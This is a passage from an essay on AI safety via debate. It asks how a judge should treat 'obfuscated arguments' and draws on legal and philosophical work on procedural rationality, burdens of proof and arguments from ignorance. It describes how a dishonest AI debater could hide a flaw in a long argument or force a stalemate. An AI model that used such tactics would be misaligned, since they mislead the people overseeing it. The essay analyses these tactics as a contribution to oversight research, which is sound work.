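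Another reader suggested that both sides write out detailed arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand. Each could then quote short passages from the other's text, and the honest debater could point to a contradiction or an unsupported statement. The reply was that this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice. But it works only for arguments short enough to write down. For debaters limited to polynomial time, MA already allows those arguments, so the suggestion doesn't remove the limit.

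A more sceptical commenter argued that most bad arguments aren't like this. On this view, people who argue about religion or politics start from different worldviews, each nearly consistent with itself, so they will never agree on which steps are valid. This may well be true of people, but two copies of the same AI system would share most of their background beliefs and could still fail to find the flaw in an argument they both know is wrong.

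Giving up the debate format wouldn't avoid the problem. In iterated amplification, a related proposal by Christiano, a person answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones, AI systems answer those, and a new system learns to imitate the combined result. A decomposition that includes questions the system can't answer is the counterpart of an obfuscated argument. According to a reply under the post, nobody can always distinguish a wrong answer produced by such a decomposition from a right answer produced by a good one without expanding the whole tree of questions.

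### How researchers described the problem in 2025

Five years later, the main groups working on debate still considered the problem serious. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses debate as a form of amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise AI systems. It accepts that debate will fail if an honest debater can't efficiently counter arguments made in bad faith. It also accepts that a system may have reasons it can't put into words, such as statistical patterns in a large dataset or concepts with no short description in ordinary language. Even so, the company planned to focus on debate more than on any other approach to oversight, partly because researchers can study its theory before superhuman systems exist. It wanted that theory to address obfuscated arguments, among other problems.

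In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute set out what a developer would have to show before trusting an AI system trained by debate to do research inside an AI company. They compare a real debate with an imaginary exhaustive one, in which the debaters expand every argument and counterargument and a judge rules on every branch. The real debate follows one branch and should reach the same verdict with far less work. They identify obfuscated arguments as the main reason it might not, since the exhaustive debate would expose a flaw that the real one misses.

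Buhl and colleagues describe an obfuscated argument as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes had told Filan that she worried about draws as much as about a win for the dishonest debater, because a method that nearly always ends in a draw is useless.

Buhl and colleagues also discussed the worry that debaters might need enormous argument trees to turn expertise a system has learned from examples into step-by-step arguments, and that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics. They thought this especially plausible in AI research, where a good researcher's taste in projects is hard to defend by deduction. They were optimistic that the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, then unpublished, would get around obfuscated arguments, but they considered this an open question. They also wanted experiments to test whether obfuscated arguments occur as the theory predicts.

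## The view that a fair procedure with limited resources justifies its result

Barnes and Christiano judged debate by whether it could bring out everything the debaters know, and found that it fell short. Some philosophers and computer scientists would reject so high a standard. They hold that nobody reasons without limits, so a conclusion is justified if it results from a fair dispute that made good use of the time available, even if a longer dispute would have reached the opposite conclusion. In his lecture slides *Formalizing Practical Argumentation*, Prakken (1998) calls this procedural rationality. He names Rescher, Loui and Gordon as its supporters and compares it with procedural justice, the idea that a decision is just if it results from a fair and effective procedure.

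### Why a limited reasoner needs rules of dispute

The central work is Loui's *Process and Policy* (1992), a technical report that he also published as a journal article (1998). It deals with non-demonstrative reasoning, in which reasons support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, if a pub was full last Friday, that is a reason to expect a crowd this Friday, unless the pub has since closed for repairs.

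A correct mathematical proof stays correct whatever else anyone finds, so the order of the search doesn't matter. Non-demonstrative reasons support a conclusion without proving it, so an argument that nobody has found yet may change the verdict. A reasoner with unlimited resources could collect every argument before weighing them, but a limited reasoner finds arguments one at a time and has to stop before it has them all. Its conclusion depends partly on where it looked first, so it needs a rule for where to look next.

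A dispute directs the search for arguments, because at any moment one side is losing and has to find the next argument. According to Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, most of Loui's protocols require every move to change the current opinion, which is the verdict supported by the arguments so far. Under that rule, neither side can use up the time adding reasons for a conclusion that is already supported. Loui offers this control over the search as a partial justification for reasoning by dispute.

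Logicians had also tried to capture limited reasoning with logics in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion. Prakken notes that these logics are themselves computationally inefficient. Loui and Gordon concluded that resource limits belong in the procedure, not in the logic.

Loui also holds that rules which can conflict are best understood as policies that people weigh in a deliberation. The treasurer's club might have a policy of accepting itemised accounts in which nobody has found a mistake, and another of refusing figures that somebody who knows the business thinks impossible. The treasurer's accounts bring these policies into conflict. The club can keep both, and the members work out which should prevail this time, whereas if both were meant to hold in every case, one would need rewriting. The woman who runs the bar can therefore contribute to the deliberation even though she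 can't name the bad entry. In the 2018 form of recursive debate, she would lose unless she named one.

### A dispute whose verdict depends on the time allowed

In *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), which he wrote around 1990, Loui applies the idea to practical choices. He imagines phoning the decision theorist Howard Raiffa from San Francisco airport to ask whether he should rent an Alfa. Raiffa asks for a list of every relevant consideration, but Loui has no time to give one. Raiffa could model what they would lose by leaving considerations out, or start with whatever comes to mind and refine the analysis later. Loui wants a logic for the second approach.

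At first, he counts the expense, the pleasure of driving the car and a 40% chance that his department will pay. The Alfa scores 3.4 units of value and an economy car scores 2, which gives him an argument for the Alfa. When he also counts how his department chairman would react, the Alfa drops to 0.8, and the better argument is now for the economy car.

The paper also has an abstract example with three arguments, which a dispute about the club's annual dinner can illustrate. The claimant values the pub at 3 and the school hall at 1, and proposes the pub. The opponent spends an hour searching, finds a boathouse with a fine view and values it at 5. The claimant needs three more hours to find out that the boathouse has no kitchen, which lowers its value to 2.

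| Time before the vote | Latest argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 hour | the pub is worth more than the school hall | pub |
| 1 to 4 hours | the boathouse is worth more than the pub | boathouse |
| over 4 hours | the boathouse has no kitchen | pub |

The third argument defeats the second and so restores the first, without adding a new reason to choose the pub. Loui sees no need for a claimant to answer every possible objection in advance when he can answer each one as it comes up. This saves a good deal of work, but if the members vote after two hours, they choose the boathouse even though a decisive reply exists. They would have made the better choice if they had voted at once, with less information.

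Loui accepts that more thought can change a decision, and calls such changes "a fact of life." The statistician Leonard Savage, by contrast, had treated a small model of a decision as a stand-in for the complete one, so that making more considerations explicit could not alter the choice. Loui also declines to calculate the best moment to stop, because that calculation takes time too, and someone would have to calculate how long to spend on it, and so on without end. He calls this Hamlet's problem, and avoids it by accepting whatever verdict the arguments support when time runs out.

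Some courts work in a similar way. Prakken points out that in several kinds of civil procedure, an argument that a party could have made but didn't is legally irrelevant.

### Other accounts of unfinished reasoning

Rescher's *Dialectics* (1977) uses formal disputation as a model for inquiry in general. A proponent and an opponent argue before a third party, who acts as referee or judge and whom a 1980 review of the book calls the determiner. Someone inquiring alone can argue both sides. Rescher uses the idea of a provisionally adequate case, which is good enough to stand until somebody answers it. A limited reasoner can make such a case much more easily than one that nobody could ever answer. Whether a case is adequate also depends on who bears the burden of proof.

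The philosopher John Pollock built a reasoning program called OSCAR around a similar distinction. In Pollock's *The Theoretical Basis*, a chapter of the program's manual, a conclusion is justified at a given stage if some argument for it is undefeated at that stage. It is warranted if it would still have an undefeated argument once the reasoner had built every possible argument from its premises and rules. No program can in general list all the warranted conclusions and nothing else, so Pollock asks only that, for any question the reasoner is working on, it eventually reach a stage from which a warranted conclusion stays justified or an unwarranted one stays unjustified.

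Such a reasoner may never finish reasoning. If it has to act, it acts on the conclusions that are justified at the time. Pollock compares these conclusions to a defendant who is "innocent until proven guilty", since it is reasonable to rely on them without proof that further reasoning won't overturn them.

Pollock's requirement puts no limit on how long "eventually" may be. Suppose a program treats RSA-2048 as prime until it finds a factor, and searches by trying every number in turn. It would eventually correct itself, but only after more divisions than any computer could carry out. Until then, its false conclusion is justified in Pollock's sense, provided the program has no other test for primes.

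D'Agostino and Modgil (2018), in *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic*, worked on the same difficulty in Dung's argumentation frameworks. Earlier researchers who filled these frameworks with arguments in classical logic had assumed that a reasoner builds every argument its premises allow. They also required the reasoner to check that each argument's premises were consistent and that none was superfluous. For logic with "all" and "some", no algorithm can always tell whether a conclusion follows. Even with only "and", "or" and "not", the problem is probably intractable.

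D'Agostino and Modgil let the reasoner build only some of the arguments and skip both checks. They prove that it still won't accept arguments whose conclusions contradict each other, as long as it builds a certain minimum. They measure how demanding an argument is by its depth. Building the arguments up to a fixed depth is tractable, and a reasoner with more resources can go deeper. In *A Nonmonotonic Proof Theory for Dialectical Argumentation*, van Berkel (2024) develops the approach into a proof system for reasoners who don't know all the consequences of their beliefs.

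One example, put in everyday terms, shows how a debater can lose by overlooking a simple reply. Ann says that the hall is free on Friday. Ben replies that the gym is free and that the two are never free on the same day, so the hall can't be. Ann could turn his second premise against him, since if the hall is free and the two are never free on the same day, the gym isn't free. If she doesn't think of this, Ben is winning, although she has an adequate defence.

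Under the older rules, an argument with contradictory premises didn't count as an argument. Now the claimant may put forward an argument without checking that its premises are consistent, and the opponent has to suppose them for the sake of argument and derive any contradiction herself. People do argue this way, as D'Agostino and Modgil say. But this change moves work from the claimant to the opponent, and if he has a million premises, she may not be able to do it.

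### When a false claim survives the search

If nobody objects to an obfuscated argument before time runs out, its conclusion is justified in Loui's sense. In Pollock's sense, it is justified but unwarranted. Usually, however, the opponent can give a reason to doubt the conclusion but can't give one against any particular step.

Pollock doesn't discuss this situation, but his rules for defeat give an answer, and his treatment of lotteries makes it easier to see. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, there is an excellent reason to believe that each ticket will lose. These million beliefs can't all be true, because one ticket must win, and there is no more reason to doubt one than another. Under Pollock's rule, they defeat one another collectively, so none of them is justified.

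The steps of an obfuscated argument are much like the tickets. Each looks correct, but if the conclusion is false, at least one of them must be wrong. If the judge already accepts that the conclusion is false, the steps defeat one another as the tickets do, and the argument fails without anyone having found the flaw. But a judge who is already certain has little need for a debate. More often the opponent has a good but inconclusive reason to doubt the conclusion, such as the bar's poor winter. If her reason is about as strong as the claimant's, it joins the set of beliefs that can't all be true and is defeated with the rest. Neither the treasurer's claim of a surplus nor the opponent's belief that the club made a loss is then justified.

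Prakken's slides describe a similar stalemate that arises differently. In his example, the claimant says that two parties have a contract because one made an offer and the other accepted it. The opponent replies that the acceptance came late. The claimant answers that a late acceptance counts if the other party recognised it, and that the other party did. The opponent concedes the rule but denies that the acceptance was recognised. The claimant is ahead in the exchange of arguments, but under Prakken's rule he wins only if the opponent has also conceded every premise he relies on, so nobody wins. An opponent who faces an obfuscated argument could likewise refuse to concede some of the steps, though she would have to guess which ones.

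So even on this view, a claim that survives a short search isn't automatically justified. It also has to overcome the reasons against the conclusion as a whole. An honest opponent does better under this standard than under a rule that she must find the flaw. But the judge then has to weigh one large argument against another, which is the task Barnes and colleagues wanted to spare the judge in the debate about water pipes. A dishonest opponent can also force a stalemate against a correct argument by making her doubts about its conclusion sound as good as the evidence for it.

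### Equal time and unequal work

The main objection to the view is that equal treatment isn't fair when arguments take little work to build and a lot to refute. This follows from applying the literature on procedural rationality to obfuscated arguments, though the literature itself doesn't raise it. Suppose the treasurer spent twelve hours on his accounts, and the members give the woman who runs the bar twelve hours to examine them. At five minutes an entry, she can check 144 of the 3,000, so if only one is bad, her chance of finding it is just under 5%. For a 95% chance she would need nearly 240 hours. Equal turns are even less fair if he can present 3,000 entries in one turn and she can challenge only one in hers.

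The formal definitions of fairness don't help the opponent. Prakken calls a protocol sound if a proponent who wins has an argument that is provable from what the two sides have said. He calls it fair if a side whose position becomes provable can win any continuation in which nobody adds new information. He proves that one of his protocols has both properties by showing that the side in the right always has a winning move and that the rules always allow it. He doesn't count the work of finding that move. If both sides accept the rules of arithmetic, it follows that a certain 309-digit number divides RSA-2048. A protocol that lets the opponent say so at any time can be fair in Prakken's sense even if she never finds the number.

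One reply is to give more resources to the side with the harder task. Dialogical logic, which treats a proof as a game between two players, offers a precedent for unequal allowances. As *Arguing Ecosystem Values with Paraconsistent Logics* (2019) describes it, each player declares a rank, the number of attacks and defences that player may make, and the two ranks can differ. Prakken also mentions that Loui's protocols represent resources explicitly. Using such allowances to compensate for a harder task is an inference from these sources, which don't propose it.

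Giving the opponent a fixed multiple of the claimant's time would work in the treasurer's case, since the members could allow twenty hours of checking for every hour he spent. No fixed multiple is enough in Barnes and Christiano's logic example, because ten more rounds require only twenty more claims from the claimant but make a random search about a thousand times as long. The judge would also have to know how hard the search is before granting the time, and an opponent with no case can always ask for more time.

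The two sides could instead argue about the rules as they go. Prakken reports that Gerard Vreeswijk studied "self-modifying" protocols, in which players may debate whether to change the protocol, and that Gerhard Brewka designed protocols in which players can dispute whether a move is legal. An opponent might use such a rule to ask for an extension, or to ask the judge to disallow a long argument when a shorter one would do. This application, which is also inferred, runs into Hamlet's problem because arguing about an extension uses up time the sides have for the search.

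D'Agostino and Modgil mention a remedy for cases like Ann's, a "dialogue manager" that prompts each side to make arguments it could build but has missed. This would help Ann, whose reply takes one line, but not someone looking for a factor of RSA-2048, because the manager can't find the factor either.

Loui and Pollock would both add that the verdict is provisional. If the bad entry turns up next spring, the members can correct the accounts. This is more reassuring if they can undo what they did in the meantime and if someone will keep looking for errors. Returning the wrong rental car is easier than recovering from having spent a surplus the club never had.

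A more promising reply starts from the definition in Prakken's slides, which requires a procedure to be effective as well as fair. A defender of the view could say that a procedure which lets most false claims through isn't effective, so surviving it doesn't justify a claim. Loui leaves some room for this reply, since he thinks that reasoners should choose their search strategies in advance and that good strategies avoid both acting too early and delaying hopelessly. Someone could extend the idea by running a procedure on disputes whose answers are already known and counting how often false claims survive.

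That extension is again an inference, and it changes the view considerably. Loui's reasoner needed only the arguments presented so far, whereas a reasoner who relies on a procedure's record needs evidence of how often the procedure gets things right. Someone has to obtain that evidence by other means, and nobody has known answers to check against for the questions on which people most need debate. A good record on ordinary disputes may also be weak evidence of how well the procedure handles arguments that a claimant has built to defeat the search.

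## The view that the burden of proof should decide unresolved cases

A fair dispute can end with neither side having made its case. The members of the treasurer's club could then postpone the vote, but a court has to find for one side. Courts therefore use a burden of proof, which sets in advance which side loses if the matter stays unresolved. A judge who faced an obfuscated argument could do the same. Nobody would have to find the flaw, because the judge would only need to know which side had the burden of proof.

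*You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994) discusses Gaskins's view that these rules compensate for "practical ignorance". Courts create some of this ignorance themselves by refusing to hear third-hand reports of what a witness said or a layperson's guesses about technical matters. With an obfuscated argument, the ignorance comes from the amount of work needed to search for a flaw.

### Three burdens in one trial

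*A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) separates several things that lawyers call "burden of proof" and expresses them in logic. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on an issue, and a party that fails to do so loses that issue at once. The burden of persuasion determines who loses at the end if the evidence leaves the judge or jury in doubt. The tactical burden falls on whichever side would probably lose if no more evidence came in. The law assigns the burdens of production and persuasion, but the tactical burden depends only on how the argument is going.

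Their main example is a murder trial. The prosecution has to produce evidence of a killing and of intent, and prove both beyond reasonable doubt. Once it has done so, the jury will probably convict, so the tactical burden is on the defence, which pleads self-defence. The prosecution can't be expected to anticipate every excuse, so the defence has the burden of production on this issue. It calls a witness who says that the victim threatened the accused with a knife. The judge then considers whether reasonable people could disagree about self-defence given only this testimony. If they couldn't, the defence loses the issue as a matter of law. If they could, the defence has met its burden of production, which plays no further part in the trial.

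The burden of persuasion is still on the prosecution, which has to show beyond reasonable doubt that the accused did not act in self-defence. The tactical burden is now on the prosecution too, so it calls a witness who says that the accused had time to run away. This shifts the tactical burden to the defence, which shifts it back by showing that the witness was a friend of the victim. If the prosecution has nothing to add and the jury is left in doubt, the jury must acquit, even if it isn't convinced that the accused acted in self-defence.

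In a civil case, the same amount of doubt can have the opposite effect. Suppose a woman accepted an offer and now says there is no contract because she was insane at the time. She generally has the burdens of production and persuasion on her insanity, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the contract stands.

Prakken and Sartor's logic, like Dung's, works with conflicts between arguments. Two conflicting arguments defeat each other unless there is sufficient reason to prefer one, in which case the preferred argument strictly defeats the other. A statement is justified if some argument for it survives every conflict, overruled if justified arguments defeat all the arguments for it, and defensible if the conflict can't be resolved. A party meets its burden of persuasion by having a justified argument when the evidence closes. It therefore has to strictly defeat every counterargument, while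 the other side only needs one counterargument that isn't strictly defeated. The standard of proof determines how much stronger an argument must be to strictly defeat another. A party can find out who has the tactical burden by applying the same test earlier, as if the trial ended at that point.

An older version of the logic made one party the proponent throughout, so the other party only had to raise doubts. This didn't fit the case of the woman with the contract, who has to do more than raise a doubt about her sanity. Prakken changed the rules so that each party is the proponent of whatever it has to prove.

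In the treasurer's club, the outcome depends almost entirely on the burden of persuasion. Both sides easily meet a burden of production, since the treasurer has 3,000 entries and his challenger has the bar's poor winter. She may well have the tactical burden, but knowing that she ought to find the bad entry doesn't help her find it. If the accounts and the poor winter defeat each other, the surplus is merely defensible. The members then reject the accounts if the burden of persuasion is on the treasurer, and approve them if it is on her.

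### The risk of nonpersuasion

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) examines an example from outside the courts that the American evidence scholar Wigmore used to explain the burden of proof. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M to keep his money. M will invest only if he can learn that the property is profitable, so if he stays in doubt, he does nothing and B wins. A therefore bears what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. B can win by staying silent, but he takes some risk, because he can't tell how little it might take to persuade M.

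As the paper's conversation continues, A says an expert town planner expects prices in the area to rise. B replies that the planner is A's brother-in-law. A admits this but says many other experts agree. Throughout, B only needs to leave M doubting whether the investment will pay, and never has to show that it will lose money.

The burden falls on A because M's default is to keep his money. In Wigmore's view, litigation differs mainly in that the law assigns each side the propositions it must prove. Many questions in AI debate have no such default. If one debater says that the water level rises when the ice melts and the other says that it falls, doing nothing doesn't favour either answer. Whoever designs the debate has to choose a default, and a poor choice gives one side an advantage unrelated to the physics.

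### How strong a case has to be

A burden also needs a standard, which determines how good a case must be to meet it. Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, define four standards for a computer model of legal argument. In their model, an audience, such as a jury, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. An argument counts only if the audience accepts each of its premises and none of its exceptions. The standards, from weakest to strongest, are:

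- Scintilla of evidence: at least one argument for the claim counts.
- Preponderance of evidence: the strongest argument for the claim outweighs the strongest one against it, by however little.
- Clear and convincing evidence: in addition, the strongest argument for the claim has a weight above some threshold α, and its lead over the strongest argument against is greater than another threshold β.
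- Beyond reasonable doubt: in addition, the strongest argument against the claim has a weight below a threshold γ.

Gordon and Walton let the rules of each kind of dispute set the thresholds. Suppose α is 0.8, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. If the best argument for a claim weighs 0.9 and the best argument against it weighs 0.3, the case is clear and convincing, but it leaves a reasonable doubt because 0.3 is above γ.

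Only the strongest argument on each side matters, because arguments are rarely independent and adding their weights would often count the same evidence twice. Two witnesses who agree normally make a stronger case than one. But if they come from a group whose members are more likely to back each other up when lying than when telling the truth, their agreement weakens the case.

An obfuscated argument does rather well in this model because its premises only have to be acceptable one at a time, and each looks fine. The audience can still give the whole argument a low weight because it has so many steps, but the model has no method for working out how low that weight should be.

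Unlike the law, the model also gives every statement a proof standard, whether or not anyone has to prove it. A court first puts the burden on one side, then applies the standard only to what that side has to prove. In the murder trial, the prosecution must disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt, and no standard applies to the defence's claim of self-defence.

This difference can change a verdict. In the model, self-defence starts as an exception to the prosecution's argument, and an exception blocks an argument only if it meets its own standard. A jury that couldn't decide about self-defence would find that the exception hadn't met its standard, and would convict. To prevent this, Gordon and Walton turn the exception into an ordinary premise, "there was no self-defence", once the defence has produced some evidence. The prosecution then needs a positive argument for that premise. Proving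 that the witness who mentioned the knife was lying would remove the only evidence of self-defence, but in the model it wouldn't support the prosecution's premise.

When arguments are obfuscated, the judge often has little besides doubt on which to base a decision. A model used for such arguments must therefore make clear who benefits from doubt.

### When failure to refute is evidence

A judge who puts the burden on the opponent accepts a claim because nobody has refuted it. Logic textbooks call this an argument from ignorance and usually treat it as a fallacy. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a typical example. Walton asked how the fallacy relates to the burden of proof, since the two look much alike.

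Gaskins thought that such reasoning was spreading from the courts into public life, and summed it up as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". According to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, the legal scholar Allen replied that courts have to decide without certain knowledge, so an argument from ignorance is legitimate there. He added that everyone in a trial knows the standards of proof in advance. This is a good defence of having some rule for unresolved cases, but it doesn't show that the winning claim is likely to be true.

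Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some arguments from ignorance are good reasoning about probabilities, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. If someone has searched a small kitchen thoroughly and found no mouse, there probably isn't one, but someone who only glances into a barn could miss dozens. Bayindir and colleagues report experimental evidence for this account and point out that scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results.

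The same reasoning applies to a search for flaws. Suppose the judge thinks that an argument is 50% likely to contain a flaw. Let *D* be the chance that the opponent would have found the flaw and shown it to the judge, if there is one. Suppose also that the judge never mistakes a correct step for a flaw. A correct argument then always survives, and a flawed one survives with probability 1 − *D*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a surviving argument is flawed is

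0.5(1 − *D*) / [0.5(1 − *D*) + 0.5] = (1 − *D*) / (2 − *D*)

Suppose there are 1,000 such arguments, of which 500 are flawed. If *D* is 0.01, the opponents refute five, and 495 of the remaining 995 are flawed (49.7%). If *D* is 0.9, they refute 450, and only 50 of the remaining 550 are flawed (about 9%). If a single entry in the bar's accounts is wrong, an evening's checking gives the woman who runs the bar a *D* of 0.01, so the members learn almost nothing about the accounts when she reports that she has found nothing.

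Gordon and Walton would object to the numbers. They hold that probability theory applies only where people have the relevant statistics, and that people argue about facts because they usually don't have them. But the main result doesn't depend on starting at 50%. Survival multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *D* whatever the judge believed at first, so the odds barely change if *D* is close to zero.

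The judge usually has to guess *D*. If it is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.9, a surviving argument is about 35% likely to be flawed. That figure can be too low, because the claimant can choose his argument. If opponents find 90% of the flaws in ordinary arguments and 1% of those in obfuscated ones, a dishonest claimant will use an obfuscated one, and an estimate of *D* from disputes in which nobody was trying to hide anything will be far too high.

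More opponents help if they don't all miss the same flaws. If ten opponents each have an independent 50% chance of finding a flaw, an argument that survives all ten is only about 0.1% likely to be flawed. Ten copies of one AI system may all miss the same flaws. If they always do, the figure is 33%, the same as with one opponent.

So the judge can infer little from an argument's survival without reason to think that opponents can find flaws of that kind.

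### Whether both sides should carry the same burden

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, think that people are far too quick to put the burden of proof on one side. They argue that when the only aim is to find the truth, both sides should normally give reasons for their claims, and neither should win by default. In their view, an uneven burden is justified if it serves the purpose of the discussion, but it rarely helps anyone find the truth.

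They allow uneven burdens in law because the law also protects rights. In a New Zealand case, the police found marijuana in a man's pocket, but the judge ruled the search unreasonable, refused to admit the evidence, and dismissed the charge. A court that cared only about the truth would have admitted it. They also allow uneven burdens when safety is at stake. If a handyman borrows a householder's ladder to clean the gutters, someone has to show him that the ladder is safe, because an uncleaned gutter matters much less than a fall.

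Their other example is formal debating, which resembles AI debate fairly closely. Under the guidelines of a debating association in Auckland, an argument "however weak, stands until it is rebutted". An adjudicator can't penalise a mistake that the other team hasn't pointed out. This makes sense in a contest of skill, where judges mark teams partly on noticing mistakes. Dare and Kingsbury remark that it would be a peculiar rule for anyone who wanted to know the truth about the topic. The 2018 form of recursive debate has much the same rule, which Irving and colleagues could justify because they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

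Placing the burden of proof on a new theory can also delay acceptance of a true one. In the early 1980s, doctors thought that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. In 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report evidence that a bacterium caused them. In one of their studies, every participant with a duodenal ulcer had the bacterium. An Australian medical society rejected the report for its annual meeting, though it accepted 59 of the other 66 submissions. A trial in 1988 demonstrated the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health didn't accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury blame the delay on too heavy a burden of proof for the bacterial theory.

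*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* replies that "burden of proof" covers two requirements. An attitudinal burden is the requirement to have enough evidence for what one believes. The paper agrees with Dare and Kingsbury that this burden falls equally on a claim and its denial when truth is the only aim. Evidence that makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount, so neither can require stronger evidence than the other. A dialectical burden is the requirement to supply evidence during a discussion. It is often uneven, even when everybody wants only the truth, because people have limited time and someone has to make the next contribution. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct doesn't normally have to defend the claim, but someone who denies it does.

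The weight of a dialectical burden is the effort needed to meet it. That depends on how strict the standard is, how much the question matters, and how easily a reasonably capable person could find the evidence. A prosecutor with a smoking gun has a lighter burden than one who alleges a poison that takes twenty years to act, although both must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

This partly settles the dispute for obfuscated arguments. The treasurer and his opponent can face the same standard and still have very different amounts of work to do. A judge who holds both to the same standard of evidence, as Dare and Kingsbury recommend, can still ask the treasurer to do the next piece of work if he can do something useful with less effort than his opponent can. Some later AI debate protocols similarly put more of the burden on the claimant.

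Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, question whether a discussion needs a winner. A court has to reach a practical decision, but people in a critical discussion often want only to become more or less confident of something. It may not matter whether their confidence passes a threshold such as reasonable doubt. The judge of an AI debate could likewise report a probability. After a weak search for flaws, an honest report would stay close to the judge's initial probability. Such a report avoids an arbitrary verdict but is of little use to someone who has to decide whether to act on the answer.

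### What each allocation costs

Suppose that no claimant can prove that any of the same 1,000 arguments is free of flaws. When *D* is 0.01, a judge who puts the burden of proof on the opponent accepts all 500 correct arguments and 495 flawed ones. A judge who puts it on the claimant rejects all 1,000, including the 500 correct ones.

Which rule is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. With a 50% prior, a judge minimizing average harm should accept a surviving argument only if accepting a flawed one is less than 1/(1 − *D*) times as bad as rejecting a correct one. That limit is 10 when *D* is 0.9. It is only 1.01 when *D* is 0.01, so the search for flaws hardly affects the decision, and the judge should avoid whichever error is worse. Dare and Kingsbury quote the saying that it is better for a hundred guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail. A judge who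 applied that ratio to arguments would need opponents who find 99% of flaws before accepting one that survived.

The proportion of flawed arguments wouldn't stay at 50% either, because debaters would adapt to the rule. If opponents bear the burden and rarely find flaws, dishonest claimants have an incentive to make more obfuscated arguments. Once 90% of arguments are flawed, nearly 90% of the unrefuted ones are too. If claimants bear the burden, a dishonest opponent can win by refusing to be convinced, and honest claimants will keep to conclusions they can support with short or robust arguments. Training an AI system under that rule might keep much of its knowledge out of its answers.

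A further difficulty arises when both debaters defend an answer, because each is then a claimant. If each has to prove its own answer and neither can, the judge has no answer.

*Understanding Evidence* (2018) lists policy, possession of the evidence, and probabilities as considerations for assigning a legal burden of proof. Courts don't ordinarily make a party prove facts that only its adversary knows. That principle would count against a claimant who knew where the flaw in his argument was. It helps little when two copies of the same system debate an obfuscated argument, since neither knows where the flaw is. Probabilities help only if someone knows how often such arguments are false. That mostly leaves policy, which here means deciding which error is worse.

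A judge can assign the burden of proof separately for each issue. In an imaginary lawsuit in Prakken's *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (2008), a man claims €500 under a contract. When the defendant denies that the signature is hers, the judge makes the man prove that it is. She then produces a court document declaring her insane. When he says it isn't genuine, the judge makes him prove that too, because the document looks official. The burden depends on the kind of evidence in dispute. In a debate, a judge could likewise put the burden on the opponent for sums and quotations, where mistakes are easy to find, and on the claimant for steps where they aren't.

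The two sides may also disagree about who should have the burden. Prakken and Sartor, in *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion* (2007), built a logic in which the parties can argue about this like any other issue. An opponent who faced a million-step argument could then argue that the claimant should have the burden because he chose to use so many steps. The claimant could answer, sometimes correctly, that the truth is complicated.

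## The view that the claimant must write out the argument or show it can be checked

A judge who puts the burden of proof on the claimant must still decide what the claimant has to produce to meet it. The judge could require the claimant to write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. If that would take too long, the judge could instead require the claimant to show that people can settle the kind of questions the argument relies on. Most of the theory behind this view starts from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024).

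### Writing out every step

The 2018 theory gave the honest debater unlimited computing power, so a debate could count as sound even if she could win only by trying every possible solution to a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient if both the honest debater and the judge can play their parts with limited work, even when the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

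The motivating example is a contract drafted by an AI system. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so somebody needs to be sure of every passage, but lawyers can't read a whole contract carefully for every training example.

Suppose that both sides know a procedure of *T* steps that would answer the question. Some steps are mechanical, and others need a human judgement, such as whether a clause is clear. The debate has three moves:

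1. The claimant carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. The opponent names one step that she says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and checks it. The claimant wins if the step is correct, and the opponent wins if it isn't.

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest side wins whatever the dishonest side does. The honest side's work grows as *T* log *T*, which is little more than the work of carrying out the procedure once. The judge needs at most one human judgement, however long the argument is.

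The debaters have to predict what a person would say at each step, and only the judge asks a real person. After training, nobody asks a person, and users trust the claimant's answer as long as the opponent points out no flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Her plan is to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse those. The claimant carries out the plan and quotes from each study to justify his decision about it. If the opponent objects to one decision, a person looks only at that study. The researcher can also leave the plan to the claimant, who then has to justify it step by step, and the opponent can dispute any step.

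### Why obfuscation fails under this rule

To find a flaw, the opponent carries out the procedure herself and compares her results with the claimant's. The first step where the results differ must be wrong, because everything it depends on is the same in both records.

The rule doesn't shorten this search. If the treasurer had to record a check of every entry against its receipt, his opponent would still need 250 hours to repeat the checks. The members would need only five minutes to look at the one receipt she named. The theorem rules out obfuscated arguments by assuming that the honest side has the resources to go through the whole written argument.

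So a claimant can't use an argument too long to write out. He could never write out his argument that RSA-2048 has no factors, but his opponent could easily write out the Miller–Rabin test.

She can still lose to a short argument if she can't judge its steps, as Barnes did with the two pipes. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the debaters predict human judgement accurately on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate AI systems. They leave open whether a weaker one would be enough, and what happens when people are wrong about some steps.

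### How little the judge has to read

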